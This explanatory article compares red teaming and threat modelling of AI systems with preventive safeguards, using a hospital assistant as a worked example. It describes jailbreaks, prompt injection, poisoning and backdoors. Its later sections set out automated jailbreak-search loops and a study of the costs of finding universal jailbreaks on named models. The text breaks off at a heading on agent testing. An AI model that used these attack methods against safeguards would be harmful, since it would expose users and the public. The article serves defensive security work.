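# Red teaming and threat modelling of AI systems compared with preventive safeguards

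## What is the difference between finding failures and preventing them?

In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail. Threat modelling is a structured analysis of what could go wrong with such a system, who could cause it and how. Companies that build AI systems use both to learn how those systems fail and how people might abuse them. They also use preventive safeguards, which are measures that make a failure less likely or less damaging whether or not anyone has found it yet. Examples include checks on training data, filters on a chatbot's answers and rules that block the chatbot from accessing a payments database.

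Finding a failure reveals a problem in a system, and preventing it requires changing the system. Suppose testers get a shop's chatbot to recite a customer's home address. They now have a finding, meaning a failure that a test has produced and that others can reproduce, but customers remain just as exposed until someone alters the chatbot or switches it off. If the shop adds a filter for addresses, it has changed the system, but the claim that the filter works is untested until someone seriously tries to get an address past it. Even then, a clean result (a test that ended without producing the failure it looked for) could mean that the filter is good or that the testers gave up early.

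### Four ways to attack a model

Most of the AI systems discussed here run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and write text in reply to an input called the prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), indexes more than twenty kinds of attack on AI. Four of them come up often in arguments about testing and prevention.

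A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer built it to refuse. For example, a chatbot refuses to help a student forge a doctor's note, but writes the same note when the student says it is a prop for the school play.

**Prompt injection** means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user's intent. For example, a shopper asks an assistant to compare toasters, and one seller's page contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI reader to recommend that seller. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use "prompt injection" for a wider class that includes instructions the user types in. They trace the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through one channel, and they compare it to a flaw that has let attackers slip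 commands into databases for decades.

**Data poisoning** means planting examples in training data to change what the trained model does. For example, spammers can flood a mail service with messages so that its filter learns to let their later mail through. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. They also list Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down within a day, after users had poisoned it through conversation. Both systems kept learning from what the public sent them. Poisoning is harder when a developer trains on data it has already gathered, because the attacker has to get examples into that collection first, though developers who scrape the open web give attackers many places to plant them.

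**Extraction of training data** means prompting a model to reproduce text it was only supposed to learn from. For example, someone types the first half of a stranger's email signature, and the model completes it with the stranger's phone number.

These attacks require different kinds of access. An attacker can attempt a jailbreak or an extraction just by sending the model queries. Prompt injection requires control of a document that the model will read, and poisoning requires control of some of the training data. A safeguard on the chat window can't prevent poisoning, because the attacker tampered with the data months earlier. This is the main reason developers need safeguards at every stage of a system's life.

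### From data collection to daily use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. It divides an AI system's life into six stages, which overlap and are often carried out by different companies. Suppose an online pharmacy wants an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds.

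Threat modelling can start before any of this exists. The pharmacy's team writes down who might want to misuse the assistant (a customer seeking a refund he isn't owed, a fraudster who knows that the assistant reads incoming mail) and how each might go about it. Red teamers use the answers to decide what to attack, and engineers use them to decide where to put safeguards. The answers become outdated whenever the design changes.

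The first stage is data collection and curation, in which developers gather text, remove duplicates and strip out harmful or private material. The safeguard here is data validation, which means checking the data's origin, integrity, format and content. For example, the publisher of a dataset can post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files, and the developer can compute it again after downloading. If the two hashes differ, the data changed on the way.

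The next stage is pre-training, in which the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't yet fit for customers. A developer who wants to guarantee that the model can't reveal much about any single record has to build that guarantee into the training. The best-known method is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change the result of training.

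In post-training, the developer refines the base model with further examples and rewards for good answers, and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Red teaming begins in earnest here because testers can now converse with the model. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification, so most large models are tested before they are finished. Vassilev and colleagues nonetheless treat evaluation as a separate stage before broad release, which includes automated scans for vulnerabilities, targeted attacks by experts, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws.

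The fourth stage, system integration, turns a model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Our pharmacy connects its model to the mailbox and the refund tool, which opens a route for prompt injection that didn't exist when the developer tested the model. A red team that attacked only the bare model has learned little about this route. The pharmacy can also restrict permissions at this stage, for example by capping each refund at £20 whatever the model writes. Such limits follow an approach described by Vassilev and colleagues, in which the designer assumes that the model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it, and arranges the rest of the system to reduce the harm.

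The assistant is then deployed, and it is monitored and updated for as long as it is in use. The pharmacy can release it to a few hundred customers first, screen its inputs and outputs, and have staff approve large refunds. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that a human check is often too slow to be practical and that people tend to trust an AI system more than they should. Testing also has to continue, because an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, and the result may change when somebody invents a new attack or the developer trains the model further.

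### Why neither can replace the other

Turning a finding into protection takes a good deal of further work. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, say an organisation has to track the issues its testers report, rank them by risk, put mitigations in place, and then verify that the fixes haven't introduced new problems. They argue that red teaming without these steps is merely "performative". Sometimes the steps can't be completed. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download a copy, and Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no way to roll back all the copies afterwards. If a red team finds a dangerous flaw the week after such a release, the developer can use the finding in its next model but can't apply it to the copies already downloaded.

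A sandbox confines an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) to a closed environment. Because it limits what the agent can reach and does not depend on a list of known attacks, it blocks harms that no tester has imagined. Red teaming cannot do this, which gives some support to the view that prevention is what matters and that testing is preparation for it.

Safeguards have drawbacks, and they fail in ways their designers don't foresee. Vassilev and colleagues note that removing toxic text from the training data may also weaken a model's ability to recognise it. Limits on how people may query a model get in the way of legitimate uses. Developers can't apply every safeguard at full strength, so they need threat models and red-team findings to judge which failures are likely. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that AI-based filters can themselves be attacked, and that their failures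 may be correlated with those of the model they monitor, so that an input that gets past one tends to get past the other. If so, a company that multiplies the two failure rates as if they were independent will underestimate how often both fail, and only attacks on the model and filter together will reveal the error.

Differential privacy depends less on testing than most other safeguards do, because it comes with a proof that covers even attacks nobody has invented yet. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend that developers attack their own training procedure to complement the theory. Proofs that a model meets a safety condition are more limited. According to Bengio and colleagues, they assume that deployment conditions match test conditions, and researchers can't yet scale them to large models.

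### Measures that do both

Some measures fall between finding failures and preventing them. The clearest example, from Bengio and colleagues, is a filter that "detects and blocks" harmful inputs or outputs. Detecting sounds like finding, and blocking is prevention.

A workable way to sort such cases is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if nobody had looked at the results. A filter that blocks a harmful message prevents harm even if nobody reads its log. A monitor that only records suspicious messages prevents nothing until a person acts on the record, so it is a way of finding failures. An alarm that alerts an engineer falls in between, because how much harm it prevents depends on how quickly the engineer responds relative to the speed of the attack.

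The filter's log is also evidence, but it records only the attacks that the filter blocked, not those that got through. A long log is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter works, and it can't replace a red team's attempt to beat the filter.

Adversarial training also combines finding failures with preventing them. Developers collect inputs that make a model misbehave, then train the model on them to resist such inputs. Bengio and colleagues call the result a "cat and mouse" game, in which developers patch the failures they have found while attackers look for others. A staged release also serves both purposes, because it limits how many people a failure can reach and lets the developer see how real users break the system.

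### Where red teaming came from, and how loosely people use the term

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the Prussian army adopted a tabletop simulation called *Kriegsspiel* in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) draws on other histories and dates the US military's formal use of the term "red team" to as early as the 1960s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department of Defense set up red teams to challenge the assumptions of its own planners.

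Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. Security specialists distinguish red teaming from penetration testing. By the definitions Feffer and colleagues cite, a penetration tester tries to find holes in a particular computer system, whereas a red team models an adversary and maps vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view.

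The term "red teaming" reached a wide AI audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, red teams "most often" use adversarial methods but do not have to, and the flaws they look for include discriminatory outputs and "limitations" as well as security holes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that this was much broader than the usual meaning in security, where red teaming centres on imitating an attacker.

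President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). But the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST published two months later, defines red teaming in its glossary in nearly the same terms as the order.

This definition covers almost any test, and red teaming varies widely in practice. Feffer and colleagues examined six public cases, including exercises on OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to guide later rounds. One exercise looked for risks to national security, and others for "harmful" behaviour in general. The attackers could be hand-picked experts, paid crowds or other language models, and the choice affected what they found. When crowds had limited time, some members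 kept producing whichever kind of harm was easiest, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Only half of the cases came with published examples of the failures. The researchers conclude that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". They relied on what companies chose to disclose and acknowledge that firms may do better work in private, so their evidence supports criticism of the public claims more strongly than criticism of the practice itself.

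Majumdar and colleagues argue, by contrast, that the term "red teaming" has become too narrow, because AI companies attack a finished model and ignore the people, incentives and surrounding software that determine whether a flaw causes harm. The two complaints are compatible, since the term now includes tests in which nobody plays an adversary but is applied to single models rather than whole organisations. Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming every stage of a system's life from inception to retirement, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all and how adversaries might exploit the system once it is running. At that first stage there is nothing yet to attack, so a team working through these questions is doing threat modelling, even if it calls the work red teaming.

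## How does threat modelling work for an AI system?

A threat model describes a system and lists ways it could fail, with some idea of which matter most. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) reduces the work to four questions. A team starts with "What are we working on?" and moves on to "What can go wrong?" It then asks "What are we going to do about it?" and, once the work is over, "Did we do a good job?" Adam Shostack, a consultant who once led threat modelling at Microsoft, arrived at this wording between 2006 and 2014 and asks people not to paraphrase it. He notes that the questions also work outside computing, such as for crossing a busy street.

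Suppose a hospital buys a language model to build an assistant for its patients. It fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on several years of patients' messages to its clinics. The assistant answers questions in a chat window, searches patients' records and books appointments.

### What are we working on?

Many teams draw a data flow diagram of the system. It has four kinds of element: people and organisations outside the system, processes that act on data, stores that hold it, and flows that carry it.

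Part of the hospital's diagram covers training. Patients' messages go into an archive. A fine-tuning job uses the archive and a vendor's base model to produce the model that the assistant runs on.

The rest covers daily use. A patient sends the assistant a question. If it concerns the patient's care, the assistant queries a search tool, which returns matching pages from the patient records. If the patient wants an appointment, the assistant sends a request to a booking tool, which adds an entry to the calendar. The assistant then answers the patient. Letters from other clinics about patients also go into the records, and this flow is easy to forget.

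That makes 22 elements: three outside parties (patients, other clinics and the vendor), four processes (the fine-tuning job, the assistant, the search tool and the booking tool), three stores (the archive, the records and the calendar) and twelve flows.

The team then marks the assets, meaning anything the hospital would not want lost, leaked or altered. These include the records, the calendar and the message archive. The fine-tuned model is also an asset because it may have memorised parts of the archive. Patients' health is an asset too, although the diagram has no box for it.

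The team then marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between parties or components that the hospital trusts to different degrees. One runs between the patient and the assistant, another between the vendor and the fine-tuning job, and a third between the other clinics and the records. A letter crosses the third boundary when it enters the records. The assistant may not read it until months later, when it looks like internal data but can still carry a prompt injection, so the team should draw another boundary between the search tool and the assistant.

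Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" invites a team to analyse everything, including old parts that nobody can easily change. He wants each team to concentrate on its own part. At the hospital, this could cause both teams to miss a threat. The records team has little reason to worry about a stray sentence in a letter, and the assistant team never sees the letters arrive, so the threat appears only when someone considers the two parts together. Shostack is aware of such threats, but argues that the wider the view an analyst takes, the smaller the share of the analysis that anyone can act on. That may be right for an ordinary mobile app, but when an assistant reads from one system and writes to another, somebody has to draw a diagram that covers both systems and the assistant.

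### What can go wrong?

A useful description of a threat includes the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. "Someone could steal patient data" is too vague. A better version is that a patient who knows nothing about the model, and can only use the chat window, wants to read his ex-wife's test results. A tester who reads this knows to use only the chat window and try to get another patient's results without inside knowledge of the model.

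The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which security staff know as AI 100-2, supplies a vocabulary for such descriptions. It groups attackers' goals into disrupting a system, corrupting its output, breaching privacy and, for models that generate text or images, misuse. It also separates attackers who know the model's inner workings ("white-box") from those who can only send it queries ("black-box"), and attackers who control some training data from those who arrive after training. The hospital's team might come up with these eight threats:

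| Attacker | Route | Asset | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient using his own login | Asks about someone else in the chat, and the search tool looks up whatever the assistant requests | Another patient's records | A man reads his ex-wife's test results |
| Someone who can get a letter into the records | Hides instructions in the letter, which the assistant reads during a search (prompt injection) | Records and calendar | The assistant cancels appointments or puts private details in a reply |
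| Anyone with access to the chat | Prompts the model to continue text from the archive (extraction) | Old patient messages | A stranger reads what somebody wrote to the clinic |
| An employer curious about an employee | Tests whether messages with the employee's details were in the training data (membership inference) | The fact that the employee wrote to the clinic | The employer learns that the employee sought help for an addiction |
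| Someone who sends the clinic many messages before training | Plants examples in the archive (data poisoning) | The assistant's advice | The assistant tells patients with chest pain to wait |
| Someone who tampers with the vendor's base model | Builds in hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off (a backdoor) | The fine-tuned model | The assistant ignores its restrictions whenever the phrase appears |
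| A prankster with a script | Books every free slot through the chat | The calendar | Patients who need an appointment can't get one |
| Nobody | The assistant misreads a record and the patient trusts its answer | The patient's health | Someone takes a double dose |

The last row has no attacker, and a strict security analyst might leave it out. Shostack's broad wording lets it in.

The best-known aid for drawing up such a list systematically is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The name combines the initials of six categories. Spoofing means posing as another user, for example by logging in as a different patient. Tampering means altering data, such as a calendar entry. Repudiation means being able to deny an action, as when a patient cancels an operation and later blames the assistant, and there is no log to settle the matter.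 Information disclosure covers leaks, and denial of service covers the prankster's script. Elevation of privilege means gaining access that the system normally withholds, for example by getting the assistant to run a search reserved for doctors.

An analyst applies the categories to each element of the diagram, considering spoofing and repudiation for outside parties; tampering, disclosure and denial of service for flows and stores; and all six categories for processes. The hospital's 3 outside parties, 15 flows and stores, and 4 processes give 3 × 2 + 15 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 75 combinations, each with its own checklist of concrete threats. The procedure makes the analyst check parts of the system that would otherwise be overlooked, but it also produces a lot of documentation.

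STRIDE has no specific category for prompt injection. An analyst who already knows about the attack can file it under tampering or elevation of privilege, but one who doesn't won't discover it from the categories. The double dose doesn't fit any STRIDE category. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), which proposes a threat modelling method for applications built on language models, warns that ordinary security practice is likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to these models.

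Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven developed LINDDUN, which does a similar job for privacy. Its categories are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness (people don't know what happens to their data, or can't influence it) and non-compliance. Two of them change the hospital's list. "Detecting" covers an outsider who learns that a record exists without reading it, which is the employer's aim. An analyst looking only for leaked text could easily miss this. Non-repudiation reverses one of STRIDE's categories. A security officer wants proof of who did what, but a patient who asked the assistant about an HIV test may want to be able to deny it. The hospital can't fully satisfy both, so it has to decide how much to log.

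MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages of an attack, such as gaining a first foothold or stealing data. Version 2026.07 contains 16 tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. An attacker targeting the hospital's assistant may therefore spend most of the campaign on fairly conventional hacking. MITRE also labels techniques by maturity. For example, it labels searching academic journals for details of a target's AI as "feasible", searching pre-print repositories as "demonstrated", and the broad technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, such as software or model configurations, as "realized". These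 labels help a team decide which rows of its table to prioritise.

### When the AI is the attacker's tool

Most of the table covers threats to the assistant or the data behind it. Developers of general-purpose models also worry about people who use a working model to harm somebody else, for example with a biological weapon. They build misuse threat models by tracing the steps an actor would take to cause a harm and estimating at which steps an AI's help would matter.

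A fraudster who wants to send patients fake bills has to find out who had which treatment, write convincing letters, get them to the right people and collect the money without getting caught. If his chances at these four steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, are 10%, 80%, 90% and 50%, his overall chance is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 3.6%. A model that writes flawless letters would raise his chance at the second step to 100% and his overall chance to 4.5%. If an assistant instead leaked treatment details and raised his chance at the first step to 40%, his overall chance would be 14.4%. The figures are invented, but they show why analysts look for the step that holds an actor back, since help with something he could already do well changes little.

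The weak point of such a threat model is its inputs, because nobody has good data on how often would-be attackers fail at each step. An attacker who gets stuck may also find another route that the analyst didn't include. The calculation also covers only a single attempt. An AI system that only makes letters cheaper to produce could leave the odds of each fraud unchanged and still cause ten times as many frauds, because more people would try.

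### What are we going to do about it?

Shostack avoids asking "How are we going to fix that?" because fixing is only one of the options. A team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The hospital could add a safeguard against the prankster's script, drop the booking feature, accept the occasional lost slot, or make the vendor liable by contract for a tampered model. Sometimes the most useful decision is to leave something out. Shostack gives the example of a company that stops collecting pictures of identity cards at sign-up after realising that it never uses them again and would have to protect them for ever. The hospital might likewise ask whether it needs to train on real patients' messages.

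He also separates threat modelling from the repair work that follows. Once the team has recorded its threats and added the resulting tasks to a to-do list, the modelling may be over, just as teams don't count fixing bugs as part of the work of testing.

The order of the tasks depends heavily on the attacker's access. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, applies STRIDE to several scenarios and scores each threat with CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security flaws. Its score for "token wasting", in which an attacker makes a model do expensive and pointless work, is higher when the attacker needs no privileges than when he needs high ones. Similarly, the prankster's script is a minor nuisance if patients must log in to chat, but a serious problem if anyone on the internet can use the chat.

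The stage at which a team considers risk may also affect which threats it finds. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study, one that weighs risk from the start and one that leaves it to the end. The study found no difference in productivity, but the participants who began with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether the attacks were feasible. Those who left risk to the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

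A well-written row can also become a testable claim. The hospital can turn the first row of its table into "A patient logged in as himself can't get the assistant to show him a page from anyone else's record." A single counterexample would refute this, whereas "the assistant is secure" is too vague to refute. Until someone tries the attack, the row is only a hypothesis, because the search tool may already block it by checking every query against the patient's login. Even a "realized" label in ATLAS means only that a technique has worked somewhere else.

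### Did we do a good job?

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* softens this question to "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack sees the appeal for beginners but thinks the change distracts from long-term improvement. With either wording, a team needs to know how many of the threats it identified are real and how many it missed.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how many of the threats that teams reported using STRIDE were correct and how many threats they missed. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science worked in teams and applied STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers. The researchers compared the teams' reports with the threats in a published STRIDE catalogue that applied to the system. In the first two years, the ten teams reported on average 21.1 correct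 threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found, averaged 0.36. In the third year, four teams analysed a version that already had some security controls, and precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31.

So when these students named a threat, they were usually right, but they missed about two thirds of the total. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more. The students also didn't seem to realise how much they had missed, which is worrying because a team that wrongly thinks its list is complete has no reason to keep looking.

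Professionals might do better than students, but in one respect the study makes the method look better than it is. The researchers counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in the catalogue, so a kind of attack missing from both the catalogue and every team's list would not have lowered recall. Nobody has a complete list of possible threats to check against, and the catalogues for AI systems are still new.

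A list of threats with large gaps can still be useful. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling to 25 people who defend New York City's computer systems, none of whom had applied such a method before. The researchers taught a military technique called Center of Gravity rather than STRIDE. The analyst identifies the one asset a goal depends on, works out what could make it fail and who could exploit that, and then writes a defence plan. After an hour's class, participants took an average of 37 minutes to complete these steps for their own jobs.

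Two senior leaders of the organisation considered the threat descriptions accurate for 23 of the 25 participants and thought that 24 of the defence plans would address the threats identified. They judged only 16 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately. Over the next 120 days, measures from these plans blocked attempts to hijack five privileged accounts, revealed three unknown server flaws, and let staff detect and respond to 541 intrusion attempts on previously unmonitored machines.

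This is good evidence that the exercise led to useful work. Many of the measures were ordinary, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, yet the organisation had not adopted them even though it followed the official security standards. But there was no comparison group, so some other prompt to review the city's defences might have worked as well. The judges also rated what participants had written down without counting what they had missed, so recall in New York could have been as low as the students'.

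Threat modellers have less guidance for AI systems. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat modelling methods designed for AI to one company's system, in which language models read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Nine of the ten risks were relevant to the system. Two of the methods each covered four of the nine, and the third covered three and had no entry for prompt injection. None of the methods found threats from the supply chain, giving a model too much freedom to act, or false output that people believe. The tampered base model and the double dose on the hospital's list are threats of these kinds.

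The researchers did the matching themselves, on a single system, so the exact counts deserve little weight. Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the exercise. They valued the warnings about prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks. One wrote about leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers rated all three methods lowest on threats that involve human behaviour.

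Researchers have also tested whether language models could do the analysis instead. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories, and the best accuracy was 72%. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, gave a similar task to eight fairly small open models in 52 configurations. Models with extra training on telecoms or security texts didn't consistently beat general ones. Larger models tended to do better, but the researchers still didn't consider them reliable enough for the job. The test contained only six threats, and both studies used models well behind the best of late 2026. More importantly, the models only had to label threats that had already been described to them, whereas a hospital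 needs help finding the threats.

*ThreatForest* (2026) comes closer to that. In this system, several language-model agents read a project's code and draw attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps. A panel of language models scored the trees, and a judge from a different model family came within one grade of the panel on 97.6% of the graded judgements. This agreement shows that the scores don't depend on one family's quirks, but the panel and the judge could both be wrong. The developers did not measure how often the agents invent threats. They do have software reject any tree that mentions a component the project doesn't contain, and they ask a human expert to flag false alarms.

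Shostack suggests checking the list without relying on anyone's opinion of it, by tracking whether penetration tests, bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems over time. The hospital can also look up each new problem in its table. If the problem is already there, the team can ask why nobody dealt with it. A missing problem means there is a gap in the analysis, which is probably a reason to look for related gaps.

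## How do red teams probe AI systems?

A red team tries to cause a failure that someone wants to rule out. At the hospital described above, the failure might be that a patient reads a page from someone else's record. The team needs access to the assistant, a budget, and a judge (a person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded). It should produce a log of every attempt and, if any succeeded, findings that the hospital's engineers can reproduce.

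Red-team attacks can come from a few experts, a large crowd or a program, and they can target a model on its own or an agent with tools. These choices affect how much a test costs and which failures it can reveal.

### Expert manual testing

In expert testing, a few specialists work on the system for hours or weeks. A tester at the hospital might log in as one invented patient and ask about another. If the assistant refuses, she tries to work out whether the search tool blocked the query or the model declined to make it, because a different prompt may get the model to make it. Then she changes her approach and tries again. This usually produces a few findings, each with an explanation of why the attack worked, which helps the engineers more than a transcript alone.

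Red teaming mainly takes skilled people's time, and some testers measure a safeguard's strength by how long it takes to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes how his team at the UK government's AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which work for most harmful requests in a domain, and helps developers fix them. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, but the team still broke every system it tested.

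These figures date from around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. They depend on the tester as well as the model, so they are more useful for comparing models that the same team attacked than for predicting how long a different attacker would need.

### Public and crowd testing

The organisers of a public exercise write scenarios and rules, give participants access to the models, and score the results. Companies have also paid crowd workers to attack their models. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 and, according to Feffer and colleagues, published all 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models.

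*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three more recent exercises. One was a pilot run by NIST in autumn 2024 and open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled attacked three language models in three scenarios. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The pilot also helped the organisers find experts, as they then picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to attack office software at a security conference.

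Each attempt by a volunteer costs little, but the organisers have to recruit the volunteers, build an interface and check many submissions, some of which repeat the same easy attack. They can get more value from this work by reusing the attacks. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models for developers and governments, says it has a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. The company uses attacks from the competitions in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests it can run on each new model. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

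### Automated search

Software can try far more attacks than people can. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used language models to write the attacks and a classifier to spot offensive replies. Feffer and colleagues point out that such classifiers learn from existing datasets, which cover only certain types of offence. A search that relies on these classifiers will overlook other types.

A full automated search repeats four steps: propose, score, select and update. The program first proposes a batch of candidate attacks, either by combining known techniques or by having a language model write new ones. It scores each candidate by sending it to the target with a sample of harmful requests and passing the replies to a judge. The score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful. The program then selects the candidates with the highest rates and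 updates them by making variations for the next round.

For example, a program might try 200 candidate attacks on 10 requests each, keep the best 20, and make ten variations of each to get 200 for the next round. Five rounds take 10,000 queries. The output is a list of attacks ranked by success rate. Nobody has to read the replies while the loop runs, so the results depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge counts every polite opening as compliance, the search will collect polite replies that contain nothing harmful.

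A program with access to the model's weights can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the model's chance of complying, and use the result to choose the next change. A program that sees only outputs has to infer from the replies what to change next, and this usually takes more queries.

Queries are the main running cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak as roughly the price per attempt, times the number of candidates tried before one succeeds, times the number of attempts per candidate. Suppose a query costs 2 cents, one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak, and confirming one takes 103 queries. Testing every candidate in full takes about 50 × 103 = 5,150 queries, or $103. If the program first tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops the 90% that do badly, only 10% need the remaining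 95 queries. The average falls to 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per candidate, for a total of 875 queries, or $17.50. The sample sizes of 8 and 103 come from the paper, but the price and success rates are invented.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues carried out a study for FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, comparing the safeguards on four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

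The team began with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, and the other 44 strengthen, disguise or follow up on it. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team tested a sample. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from blocks that tend to work.

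The team had 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It tried every combination on 8 requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to 24 other requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on over 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

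| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Domains that were weak against one search also tended to be weak against the other, and Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new ones. However, the expert had to use the same 67 blocks as the program and so had little chance to find a new kind of weakness.

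The counts are probably too low. An attack counted as successful only if three automated judges agreed that the reply complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful content. When the team compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 600 attempts, the judges had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At those error rates, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and miss the threshold.

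The team calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost $102 to $206 to find for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on either model. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they estimate that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. All these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

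FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. That is hard to reconcile with the study, in which neither kind of search found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

The test left out attacks that adapt to the target. It covered the proposing, scoring and selecting steps of the search loop, but not the updating step. Timm and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks would have cost too much to run across so many combinations and requests. They also say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show resistance only to fixed attacks. According to the announcement, a model with no universal jailbreak in the test "is not certified secure".

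FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models. In November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July results, although all four developers had released newer models by then.

### Tests of whole agents

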